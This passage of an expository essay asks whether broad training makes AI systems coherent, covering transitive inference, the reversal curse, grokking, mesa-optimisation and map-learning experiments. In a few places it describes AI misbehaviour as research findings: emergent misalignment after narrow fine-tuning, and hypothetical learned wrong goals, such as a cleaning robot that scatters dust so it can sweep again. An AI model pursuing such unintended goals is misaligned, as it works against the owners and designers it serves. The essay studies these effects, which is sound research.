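Several kinds of neural network also pass the test. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* found networks that generalised perfectly although they had no obvious transitive structure before training. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, obtained transitive choices from ordinary least-squares estimation without assuming the items were ordered. But a linear classifier that gives each item one weight cannot store a separate answer for B and D, so it is essentially the same as the learner with scores.

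Most networks can learn both scores for individual items and separate entries for pairs. Suppose a learner's preference within a pair is the difference between the two items' scores plus an entry for that pair. Everything starts at 0, and each correction changes the two scores and the entry by the same amount. Training then ends with scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.6. The entries make up the rest of each trained gap, 0.6 for the two outer pairs and 0.8 for the two inner ones.

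| Preference | Scores only | Scores and entries | Entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C (trained) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B over D | 2 | 0.4 | Starting value |
| A over D | 3 | 0.8 | Starting value |
| A over E | 4 | 1.2 | Starting value |

The order of the trained pairs depends mostly on the entries, but all six untrained pairs still come out in the right order because the scores determine it there.

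*A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) showed that this holds for a broad range of learning models. The explanation is norm minimisation. Of all the settings that fit the training data, these models arrive at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example that sum is 2.8, compared with 4 if the learner used only the entries and 10 if it used only the scores. Several small numbers have a smaller sum of squares than one large number with the same total, so the solution with the smallest sum makes up each gap partly from the scores and partly from the entry. Even a small contribution from the scores is enough to put the untrained pairs in order.

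The theory describes the mixture with a single number, the conjunctivity factor. It equals 1 − 2*k*, where *k* is the network's internal similarity between two pairs that share one item, on a scale where a pair has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to a pair with no items in common. The factor is 0 for pure scores and 1 for a pure lookup table. Cheng and Lippl put typical networks with one hidden layer between 0 and about 0.3. They state that models with fixed internal features never make systematic errors on ordinary transitive inference as long as the factor is below 1. Consistency is therefore the normal outcome for such models, with the pure lookup table as an extreme case.

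The starting values still matter. If the entry for B and D started at −0.5, it would outweigh the 0.4 from the scores, and D would win. No training pair would correct this, but weight decay would shrink the unused entry towards zero while the trained pairs kept the scores in place. So in a mixed learner, unlike in a pure lookup table, weight decay can remove a cycle that training never penalised.

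All this applies to networks whose internal features stay roughly fixed while training adjusts how much weight each one gets. Networks can also learn new features, which helps them generalise on many tasks, but Lippl and colleagues unexpectedly found that it made them generalise poorly on transitive inference. These networks still minimise a sum of squared weights, but the sum now includes the hidden weights, and the solution that minimises it is a local code without transitivity. Minimising weights can therefore help or hurt coherence, depending on which weights are included in the sum.

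Feature learning does help with another part of coherence. An agent that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C should also be indifferent between A and C. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, prove that models with fixed features of the kind described here can't make this inference. On an untrained pair, such a model can only add a number for the first item to a number for the second. Suppose A and C belong to one group, D and F to another, and the model has to judge four untrained pairs. Its outputs for (A, C) and (D, F) have the same total as its outputs for (A, F) and (D, C), because both totals contain the same four numbers. So it can't give high values to the first two pairs, which match, and low values to the other two, which don't. On the related task of judging whether two things are the same or different,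 *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found that networks succeed when they learn features and need exhaustive training when they don't.

The learners that are best at extending an order to untrained comparisons are not the ones that are best at extending sameness, so we shouldn't expect one type of learner to extend every kind of consistency.

### Transformers and the place where they keep the comparisons

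Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, learn new features and can still judge untrained pairs correctly. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from lists of 10, 15 and 20 items. Accuracy on the trained pairs reached its maximum almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the network's internal representations of the items lined up in the hidden order.

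Singh proves that equally spaced scores are the optimal way to keep every neighbouring gap at or above a fixed size. For five items and a gap of 1, the formula gives the scores worked out above. But the proof assumes that the network compares items by a single score, so it explains the spacing better than it explains why a transformer would use scores.

Singh's result looks fragile, because no order formed without weight decay, and the order weakened if training continued past its peak. Singh reports the network from the point in training when it did best on distant pairs. A developer would have to test distant pairs to know when to stop, and choosing a network by that test is itself a way of penalising inconsistency.

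*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a network that can store the comparisons in its weights with one that has to read them from its context, the text or data that comes before a question. In the first case, seven images kept the same order throughout training, and the network answered untrained pairs correctly however far apart the two images were in that order. In the second, each example had a new random order, and the context gave the comparisons between neighbouring items. The network answered trained questions well but showed no transitive inference. The only untrained pairs it got right included the first or last item, and those can be answered by counting wins. Geerts and colleagues found a mechanism inside this network that works like a lookup table, searching the context for the matching pair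 and copying its answer.

Adding distant pairs to the training fixed the problem, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so did prior training on linear regression problems, which contain no comparisons between items. Those problems encourage a network to represent things on a numerical scale, and the network continued to do so in the ordering task. The regression training therefore removed inconsistencies in the ordering task without ever penalising them.

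Some learners work out the answer step by step instead. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, distinguish this from reading an answer off stored ranks. Distant pairs are easier with stored ranks, because a little noise is less likely to reverse a gap of 4 than a gap of 1, but harder with step-by-step reasoning, because more steps give more chances for a mistake. For forty people, distant pairs were easier on a seven-item list they had learned and harder on new items whose relations were on the screen. Transformers trained for the purpose showed the same two patterns, and so did 15 of 18 large language models, which were tested on facts such as the populations of countries in place of the learned list.

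The two methods can also disagree. Russin and colleagues gave transformers a familiar list in reverse order and asked them about the new order. When they answered directly, they tended to follow the old order. With enough reasoning steps they switched to the new one, and more distant pairs needed more steps. So a system can have one consistent method for stored knowledge and another for new information, and still give conflicting answers depending on how long it reasons.

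The transformers in this experiment had practised reasoning about distant pairs on many other lists, whereas those that failed in the experiment by Geerts and colleagues had practised only on neighbouring pairs. The results therefore don't conflict, but they show that training had rewarded the step-by-step method.

### One rewarded exception

A shared mechanism can spread inconsistency too. Some hands in Texas Hold'em poker form loops in which each is more likely than not to beat the next, so a learner has to learn a cycle to predict the winner. Cheng and Lippl studied lists that are in order apart from one such exception.

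Take the learner that uses both scores and entries, extend its list to G, and also reward it for choosing E over C. It can fit all seven trained pairs, but its scores change to the following:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.13 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.57 |

The scores now rise from C to E, and the entries for those pairs have to correct for this. Untrained pairs have no entries. The learner therefore chooses E over B, although it was trained to choose B over C, C over D and D over E. It also chooses F over C, although it was trained to choose C over D, D over E and E over F. These choices create two unrewarded loops in addition to the three-item loop that training rewarded.

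Cheng and Lippl then took four finished language models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the results of matches between sports teams and on poker hands. The models generalised transitively on lists without an exception. When a list had an exception, they still did fairly well on pairs entirely above or entirely below the loop. Some models also did well on pairs that straddled the loop, but others did worse than guessing, with less than half their answers right. In the foraging example, where selection itself favours a cycle, a useful cycle among three foods might similarly distort an animal's choices among other foods if the animal evaluates food by a shared score.

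### The reversal curse

Language models can fail at a much simpler inference. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the statements as facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Some facts always appeared with the name first, and others with the description first. A model that had learned a fact with the name first could not supply the name when given the description.

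This is a failure of coherence as well as memory, because the model gives a high probability to one sentence and a very low probability to another that means the same thing. It is milder than a cycle, since the model lacks an answer rather than having a contrary one.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence with the name first trains the model to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that the curse survives training on trillions of words because of Zipf's law, the tendency for a few things to come up very often and most to come up rarely. A rarely mentioned fact may only ever appear in one order.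 They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their normal order, and this greatly improved performance on reversed facts.

Transformers can infer B over D yet fail to reverse a sentence. One reason for this difference is that the transitive inference experiments by Singh and by Cheng and Lippl included each trained pair in both orders, so training penalised a network whose answer depended on which item came first. Another is that a score for each item is enough to choose between B and D when both are given, but not to produce a film director's name that isn't in the prompt.

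Newer training methods reduce the curse without removing its cause. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. The first, masked language modelling, lets the model use the words on both sides of the gap. The second keeps next-word prediction but first shows the model a copy of the sentence with words missing. The table gives the share of reversed facts each model completed correctly.

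| Facts | Next-word training | Masked language modelling | Next-word training with masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense animals and objects | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The largest model in this comparison had 4 billion parameters, so we can't infer from the figures how often the biggest current models fail. The curse also concerns facts stored in a model's weights. Models use facts in their context much more flexibly, so a model that looks a fact up, or writes it down while reasoning, may avoid the problem.

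The near-zero results are striking because the training data contained ample evidence that the relations were reversible. The artificial set had 40,000 possible sentences, covering 1,000 entities and 20 relations in both directions, and training left out only 200 of them. Next-word training on the other 39,800 still did not teach the model to reverse the 200 facts it had seen in only one direction.

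The masking methods succeeded only when they sometimes hid the item that the reversed question would ask for. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid it, accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets. They also found that the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and found no simple transformation linking them. The successful models seem to store each fact twice, once for each direction, much as the learner with separate entries stores each pair.

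## Why might broad and varied training make general coherence the cheapest solution?

Storing a separate answer for each comparison is practical when there are few comparisons. As training covers more of them, a single procedure that handles them all may become easier to learn than many separate answers. People who expect capable AI systems to be coherent often have this argument in mind, but they tend to combine it with a different claim, that wide-ranging work exposes more inconsistencies to penalties.

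The claim about exposure, or the argument from penalties, is that broad training removes more incoherences because it penalises more of them. This is compatible with the thesis that selection removes only the incoherences it penalises. The argument from economy is that a general solution takes fewer resources than many local ones, so training produces the general solution and thereby repairs incoherences it never penalised. This second argument contradicts the thesis.

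### More tasks, more penalties

People often respond to doubts about coherent AI by arguing that tasks require coherence, whatever kind of mind does them. A system that needs a thousand actions to finish a project can't keep undoing its own work. Conflicting actions can spoil a project in more ways when it is longer and spans more fields.

*Agency and Coherence* describes a similar process among replicators that start with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some cycle through the same situations, while others move steadily towards a particular one. According to the post, selection favours the steady ones if reaching that situation improves fitness.

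If training is long enough, penalties can apply to most of the choices a system could face, provided there aren't too many. Suppose there are 1,000 options, which form 499,500 pairs, and training draws pairs at random. About 98% of the pairs are still untested after 10,000 comparisons, but only about 2% are after 2 million. If the right choice also depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the situation, however, each pair has 1,024 versions, and 2 million comparisons cover only about 0.4% of the total. Any consistency in the untested versions has to come from something other than direct penalties on them.

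### A thousand scores or half a million rules

A learner that scores each of the 1,000 options stores 1,000 numbers, while one that keeps a separate rule for every pair stores 499,500 rules. Adding another option requires one more number for the first learner and 1,000 more rules for the second.

This comparison overstates the advantage of scores, because a learner needs rules only for the pairs that come up in training. If training covers just the 999 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 999 rules are enough, and the scores save nothing. If it covers half of all pairs, the rules take up about 250,000 numbers, while the scores still take up 1,000. The scores also order the other 250,000 pairs without any cycles. The saving therefore grows as training covers more pairs.

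Using one internal description for many related tasks can save data as well as storage. *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), a PhD thesis on machine learning, argues that a learner that does this needs far fewer examples of each task.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) apply similar reasoning to whole agents in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They ask when training will produce a mesa-optimiser, a learned program that itself searches for actions that do well by some objective. Such a program uses the same objective in every case, so its choices should tend to be consistent with one another.

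In their toy model, an agent faces *N* situations that each require completely different behaviour. Training has a total amount of effort *P* to spend. It can tune the agent's response to each situation, in which case the effort is split *N* ways, or it can spend *f*(*x*) on a search ability that adds *x* in every situation. The effort that each situation receives is then

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

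For illustration, let *P* be 100 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². The best division changes as follows:

| Number of situations | Spent on search | Effort per situation, best division | Effort per situation, tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 25 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 5 |

Search is hardly worth building for two situations, but with 20, training should devote everything to it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that evolution followed this pattern. Plants had to evolve simple responses that work across many conditions, whereas animals with nervous systems can figure out a response on the spot.

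The model rests on the assumptions that search is no harder to build when there are more situations, and that no two situations share a solution. The second assumption makes tuning look harder than it is, since a good rule of thumb often covers many situations.

In their maze example, training doesn't need to be broad to favour a general solution. Suppose a program has to find its way through one very long maze with 2,000 junctions, each offering two turnings. A list of the correct turns takes 2,000 bits. If a program that can solve any maze fits into 1,000 bits, a training process that favours short programs will select the general solver. That program can also solve mazes that training never included, even though training never penalised a failure on any of them.

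### From fair trades to a single set of values

*Agency and Coherence* quotes a related claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, which leaves it one apple short. Yudkowsky argues that training an agent out of such trades makes its parts consistent with their neighbours, and that these local consistencies add up to an imperfect approximation of one overall utility function. He compares this to arithmetic, where a person can reach a true conclusion through a long chain of reasoning about numbers, although nothing in the person's head checks each line against all the numbers.

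The mathematics of exchange partly supports this. Suppose an agent has an exchange rate for every pair of 1,000 goods, and buys and sells at the same rate. The goods form about 166 million groups of three, and a mismatch between the rates in any group lets a trader lead the agent through a series of trades that leaves it with less of the good it started with. Training doesn't have to penalise every mismatch to prevent such losses. If the rates agree in each of the 498,501 groups that include apples, only 0.3% of the total, then trading any good for any other gives the same result as going through apples, and no series of trades that returns to the starting good loses anything, however long it is.

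But those groups include every possible pair of goods. If the agent never trades lamps for saddles in training, its rate for that pair can be anything. The comparison with arithmetic has the same gap. Long calculations come out right because the rules of addition apply to all numbers, including ones the person has never added. An agent with equally general rules for valuing goods would be consistent about lamps and saddles too, but it is disputed whether training produces such rules or a separate habit for each trade.

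The claim is stronger if we treat avoiding waste as a skill. Wasteful loops resemble one another, so an agent that learns to avoid some of them may get better at avoiding others. People who had been through a money pump seem to have generalised in this way, but unlike gradient descent, they could work out why they had lost.

### Fewer representations for more tasks

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that the representations of different networks grow more alike as the networks improve, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. One reason it gives, the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions, because fewer representations are good enough for all of the tasks. If each task eliminated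 half of the remaining candidates, a million candidates would shrink to about 1,000 after ten tasks and about one after twenty.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that transferred best to new tasks had very similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. Fewer solutions fit as training tasks are added, but the ones that remain need not be general. An enormous lookup table containing the right answer for every training task would still fit, however many tasks there were. Huh and colleagues therefore add two further hypotheses, that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation and that deep networks are biased towards simple fits to the data, more strongly as they grow. The argument that broad training favours general coherence depends on this bias towards simplicity as much as on breadth.

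How far different models' representations converge is uncertain. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the usual similarity measures for chance and found that models place many of the same inputs close together but are much less similar in how they arrange inputs overall. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the overall similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that the models represent their inputs similarly but differ in how they turn these representations into answers. Consistent choices depend on both the representations and this later processing.

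In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested the multitask hypothesis in an artificial world where the right answers were known. Park trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. The seven kinds of question included the distance between two cities and whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross. Every answer was determined by the cities' coordinates, which the networks never saw.

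Networks that each learned one task developed quite different internal maps, even though nearly all answered well. Networks that learned two or three tasks had much more similar maps, even when they had no task in common. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in something close to a world map. So far, these results match the hypothesis.

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network to use them in one task, while also training it on the original material and a few examples of the other tasks. If a network works out each city's location and uses it for every task, one task should be enough to place a new city. After training on angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks to a considerable extent. After training on distances, it could use them only for distances, although distances to a few known cities are enough to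 determine a location. When Park trained it on several tasks at once, some tasks made it worse at fitting the new cities into its map.

Broad training had therefore produced a shared map without making the network use it consistently. A network that can give the distance to a new city but not the direction doesn't quite contradict itself. It resembles the language models that learn "A is B" without learning "B is A".

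The kind of breadth matters too. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that representations converge when the tasks together cover every dimension of the underlying structure. A network trained on a thousand tasks that depend only on latitude would learn nothing about longitude.

### What a broadly capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves a theorem that seems to support the argument from economy more directly. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n*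 is the largest number of steps in a sequence that it can handle competently, meaning that its chance of success on every goal up to that depth is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices contain a model of the environment. Somebody who knew only how the agent responds to different goals could work out the probability *P* of any transition with an error of at most

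√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The proof makes the agent choose between two goals. Suppose a lever works with some unknown probability. One goal is to pull it 100 times and have it work at most *k* times, and the other is to have it work more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the goals, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. An observer can repeat this with different values of *k*. If the agent switches from one goal to the other when *k* is around 30, the lever works about 30% of the time.

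If *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, a true probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within about 0.075. For a true probability of 0.001, the error bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore meet the standard while being ignorant of rare transitions. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, since they can behave perfectly without their choices revealing anything about the environment.

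The theorem derives something like a single set of beliefs from success alone, without assuming that the agent obeys axioms of rationality. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random, provided that *δ* is below a half, and to agents that can't see everything. Acting at random makes the recovered model less precise, but the agent must still learn about its environment.

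Richens and colleagues state the theorem for all goals up to depth *n*, but their proof uses only *n* of them. A good model of the environment is in principle enough to plan for any other well-defined goal in it, so a short list of tests can guarantee that the agent has the information it needs for goals that nobody tested.

The theorem can't guarantee that the agent will use its knowledge of the environment. An agent that performs well on the *n* goals and acts at random on all others meets all the proof's requirements. Something like this happened in the paper's experiment, which used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals however much they were trained, yet the models recovered from their behaviour were accurate on average. The theorem therefore gives good support for inferring knowledge of the environment from broad success. Inferring consistent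 choices everywhere from that knowledge requires an assumption about how the agent turns knowledge into choices.

### Environments that keep changing

Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, gives a different reason for expecting general methods. Psychologists have found that simple rules of thumb often beat elaborate ones in the right environment. One such rule, take-the-best, predicts which of two German cities is larger from the single most reliable clue that tells them apart, such as whether one is a capital. Other environments favour a rule that weighs all the clues.

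Animals and people face environments that change, often in ways they can't recognise at the time. They therefore need a way to choose among their rules of thumb, and it must work in many environments. Schurz argues that no simple list of the form "in this environment, use that rule" can meet this need. A complete list would amount to one method that is best everywhere, and results in learning theory show that no such method exists.

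However, one procedure weights each available method by its past success and, in the long run, does at least as well as the best of them in any environment, though it may lose a little at first. Schurz recommends using this general procedure to weight specialised methods. If somebody finds a better way of choosing for some environments, it should join the specialised methods rather than replace the general procedure.

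This is a good argument for generality but a weaker one for coherence. If one method ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, the agent will follow whichever has recently done better, so its choice between A and B may reverse even though neither has changed. Switching between methods in this way makes the agent successful without making their rankings consistent, much as a company board can do well despite having cyclic preferences.

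Humans may be able to reason correctly because of a general ability that selection did not originally favour for its own sake. In the well-known Linda problem, most people judge it more probable that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. No set of probabilities allows this. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau argues that the quick methods behind such mistakes served our ancestors well enough, and that we can avoid the mistakes because we can deliberately look for more reliable methods, such as calculating with probabilities.

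According to Papineau, pursuing truth takes two abilities that evolved for other reasons. One is understanding other minds. A four-year-old can predict that a girl will look for her sweets where she left them, even though her mother has moved them, so the child understands that beliefs can be false. The other is working out how to achieve a goal, which people can apply to the goal of having true beliefs. Papineau adds that natural selection may later have favoured the pursuit of truth directly.

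If so, people can correct inconsistencies that evolution never penalised, using abilities that evolved for other purposes. This counts against the strongest form of the thesis. It also fits poorly with the argument from economy, because the general method has not replaced the quick ones. Most people still get the Linda problem wrong until they stop and calculate.

### Cheap by what measure?

The argument from economy assumes that training finds the cheapest solution, but which solution is cheapest depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. If the measure is the number of values stored, 499,500 rules take about 500 times as many as 1,000 scores. Weight decay, however, penalises the squares of the weights. If the better option in every pair has to win by at least 1, the scores must run from −499.5 to 499.5,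 and their squares add up to about 83 million. The squares of 499,500 rules of size 1 add up to 499,500, so the penalty on the scores is about 167 times larger.

A learner that could combine the two would still use scores for part of each gap, as the mixed learner did with five items. It would therefore probably order most untrained pairs correctly, but we can't infer this from the storage comparison.

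Other biases favour patches more clearly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a penalty on running time favours models whose responses were worked out during training, because searching for an answer takes longer than looking one up. They also note that evolution builds a brain indirectly, from a limited amount of DNA, which favours compact designs, whereas deep learning sets each weight directly and so lacks this pressure.

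The best answer comes from work on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then becomes accurate on new ones after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to how strongly each mechanism can support the right answer with weights of a given size. A memorising mechanism needs larger weights as training examples are added, while a general mechanism already handles the added examples and so needs no larger weights. Above some critical number of examples, the general mechanism can therefore support the right answer just as strongly with smaller weights, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

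Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had already learned the general solution and training them further on fewer examples than the critical number. The networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on new examples collapsed. Near the critical number, a network could end up with a mixture of memorisation and the general solution, and with middling accuracy, 83% in one case.

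This is strong evidence that breadth can make training favour a general solution. It also shows that this advantage can be lost. Narrow training after broad training may bring the patches back, even if it uses only a subset of the original examples. And if there are few possible inputs, even all of them may fall short of the critical number.

### Getting there by small steps

Gradient descent can't reach a solution, however simple, if every path to it passes through worse ones. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a search procedure may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place. By contrast, each rule of thumb can help as soon as it is learned.

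*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a forum post on AI safety, generalises this into an account of evolution and deep learning. It argues that both produce collections of influences that each affect decisions in certain contexts, rather than a single fixed utility function. Its examples include fear, play and friendship, which each helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, but which people and other mammals seem to value for themselves. The post describes itself as low-confidence speculation.

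Grokking provides part of an answer here too. The network memorises first because the general mechanism is slower to learn, but it can keep what it memorised while it learns the general mechanism, as training moves weight from one to the other. A set of scores can grow in the same way, as it did in the five-item example. It is less clear whether a network could acquire planning so smoothly.

A narrow change in behaviour is not always easy to train. Training a language model further on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on many unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that fit the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong candidates. However, the misbehaviour affected some questions much more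 than others. Broad changes to a model's behaviour may therefore be easier for gradient descent to reach than narrow ones, even when they are not consistent.

### The edges of a broad distribution

Some situations lie outside training, however varied it is. Defenders of the argument from economy can reply that a general procedure still applies there. A maze solver works the same way on new mazes, and an agent that chooses by score can rank any two items that have scores.

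The reply works best for new combinations of familiar things. An agent has no score for an item it has never encountered unless it calculates scores from features such as size or sweetness, and that calculation must also work for the new item. Park's network had an excellent map of familiar cities but still couldn't reliably place new ones.

Even a perfectly coherent agent can be unpredictable outside its training conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that maximises expected utility and has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the AI saw in training. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the first succeeds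 in 80% and the second in 40%. The AI would be coherent using either model, but its choice of treatment depends on which one it uses, and an observer can't tell that from its past behaviour.

### A consistent solution with the wrong goal

The coherent solution that training produces may also pursue something its designers didn't intend. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. The goal of reaching doors and the goal of reaching red things lead to the same behaviour in these mazes, so training can't select between them. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second goal will go competently to the furniture.

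Hubinger and colleagues expect that several wrong goals will usually be simpler than the right one, so pressure for simplicity can favour them. For example, it is much simpler for evolution to make stubbed toes hurt than to make a child care directly about spreading its genes. A child with that goal would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

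One reply is that a wrong goal isn't an incoherence. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, so it would scatter the dust and sweep it up again if it could. To the owner this looks as futile as the trades that bring the cyclic chooser back to A, but each round gives the robot more of what it wants. Broader training can also help correct the goal, for instance by including doors of other colours, but only for differences that someone thinks to include.

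This separation between goals and coherence holds for an agent with one simple goal. Evolution gave people several, including food, company and the avoidance of pain. Each is a simple substitute for reproductive success, but choosing between them requires rates of exchange. Selection could adjust those rates only where the goals came into conflict. An agent with several simple goals may therefore pursue each one consistently but trade them off inconsistently in conditions its training never covered.

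## What have experiments found when trained networks leave their training conditions?

Small, specialised networks are useful for testing the two arguments because researchers can control exactly what training contains and then change the conditions. As with the animals, a failure in new conditions may be incoherence, plain error or the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Directions from an impossible map

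Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but the records didn't include the drivers' routes, so the researchers generated routes from a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set used the shortest route for each trip. Another used the shortest route after random changes to each street's length, to imitate traffic. The third used random routes. Each example listed the start, the destination and then the moves, such as north or east, and the training data included no map.

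On new trips, all the networks gave legal routes at least 96% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and treats all seven columns as available will be right about which moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

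They therefore devised two tests of consistency. The compression test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. The legal ways to continue don't depend on how the driver got there, so a network should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares two different situations and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal in only one of them. In both tests, a network counts as allowing a move if it gives the move a probability above 1%.

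| Training routes | Compression: pairs treated alike | Distinction: real differences found | Legal routes when each move has a 10% chance of a detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | At least 99% |

The compression failures count as incoherence, because the network gives conflicting answers about the same situation depending on how the driver reached it. The low distinction scores are harder to interpret. A network trained only on shortest routes should give very little probability to legal moves that lead away from the destination, so it would miss many real differences even if it had a perfect map.

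These conflicts did little harm in training. Each network's top-ranked move was almost always legal, so most of the conflicts probably concerned lower-ranked moves, which have little effect on the training score.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise fit. Even the network trained on random routes produced streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the map was much closer to the real one.

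To test whether the conflicts in the networks' implied maps mattered in practice, the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves, as if the driver had met a detour. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, the share of legal routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged just under 40 moves, and about 68% of trips of that length would include no detour, so a single detour seems to have made most of the affected routes illegal. After a detour, the moves so far no longer matched the start of any shortest route, which put the network outside its training conditions. Sending a driver down a street that doesn't exist is an error rather than an incoherence, although the conflicts in the network's implied map help to explain it.

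The network trained on random routes did far better. It still gave legal routes 74% of the time when each move had a 75% chance of being replaced at random, and 51% when the replacement was always the legal move it ranked lowest. Most of these routes must not have been in its training data, because each intersection has about two exits, which makes trillions of different 40-move walks possible.

The random-route network also had the most data, with 91 million routes compared with 31 million for the imitated traffic and 2.9 million for the shortest routes. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the network trained on 31 million routes did no better on the compression test than the one trained on 2.9 million. Broad training reduced the inconsistency, but the random-route network still failed that test half the time.

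Experiments with the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. A network trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it began making illegal moves as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced it into unusual ones. A network trained on artificially generated games did well on both consistency tests and kept making legal moves after the same kind of interference. Champions avoid bad moves, so records of their games leave out many possible positions.

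### Learning enough of the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a network trained to predict the next move in Othello and trained it further to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to work out the next move.

They also gave networks small sets of arbitrarily labelled boards and looked at how the networks labelled other boards. The networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both.

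This is roughly what the thesis predicts. If two boards allow the same moves, confusing them brings no penalty on the next turn. It can bring one later in the game, when the boards may allow different moves, but that penalty is smaller and comes less often.

A network is inconsistent if it treats the same board differently depending on the order of the moves that led to it, whereas treating two different boards alike is an error but not a contradiction. Training on Othello had mixed effects on this inconsistency. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 after training, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71. Four networks of other designs improved. For example, a simple recurrent network, which reads a game one move at a time and updates a running summary, went from 0.23 to 0.63.

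### Orbits without a law of gravity

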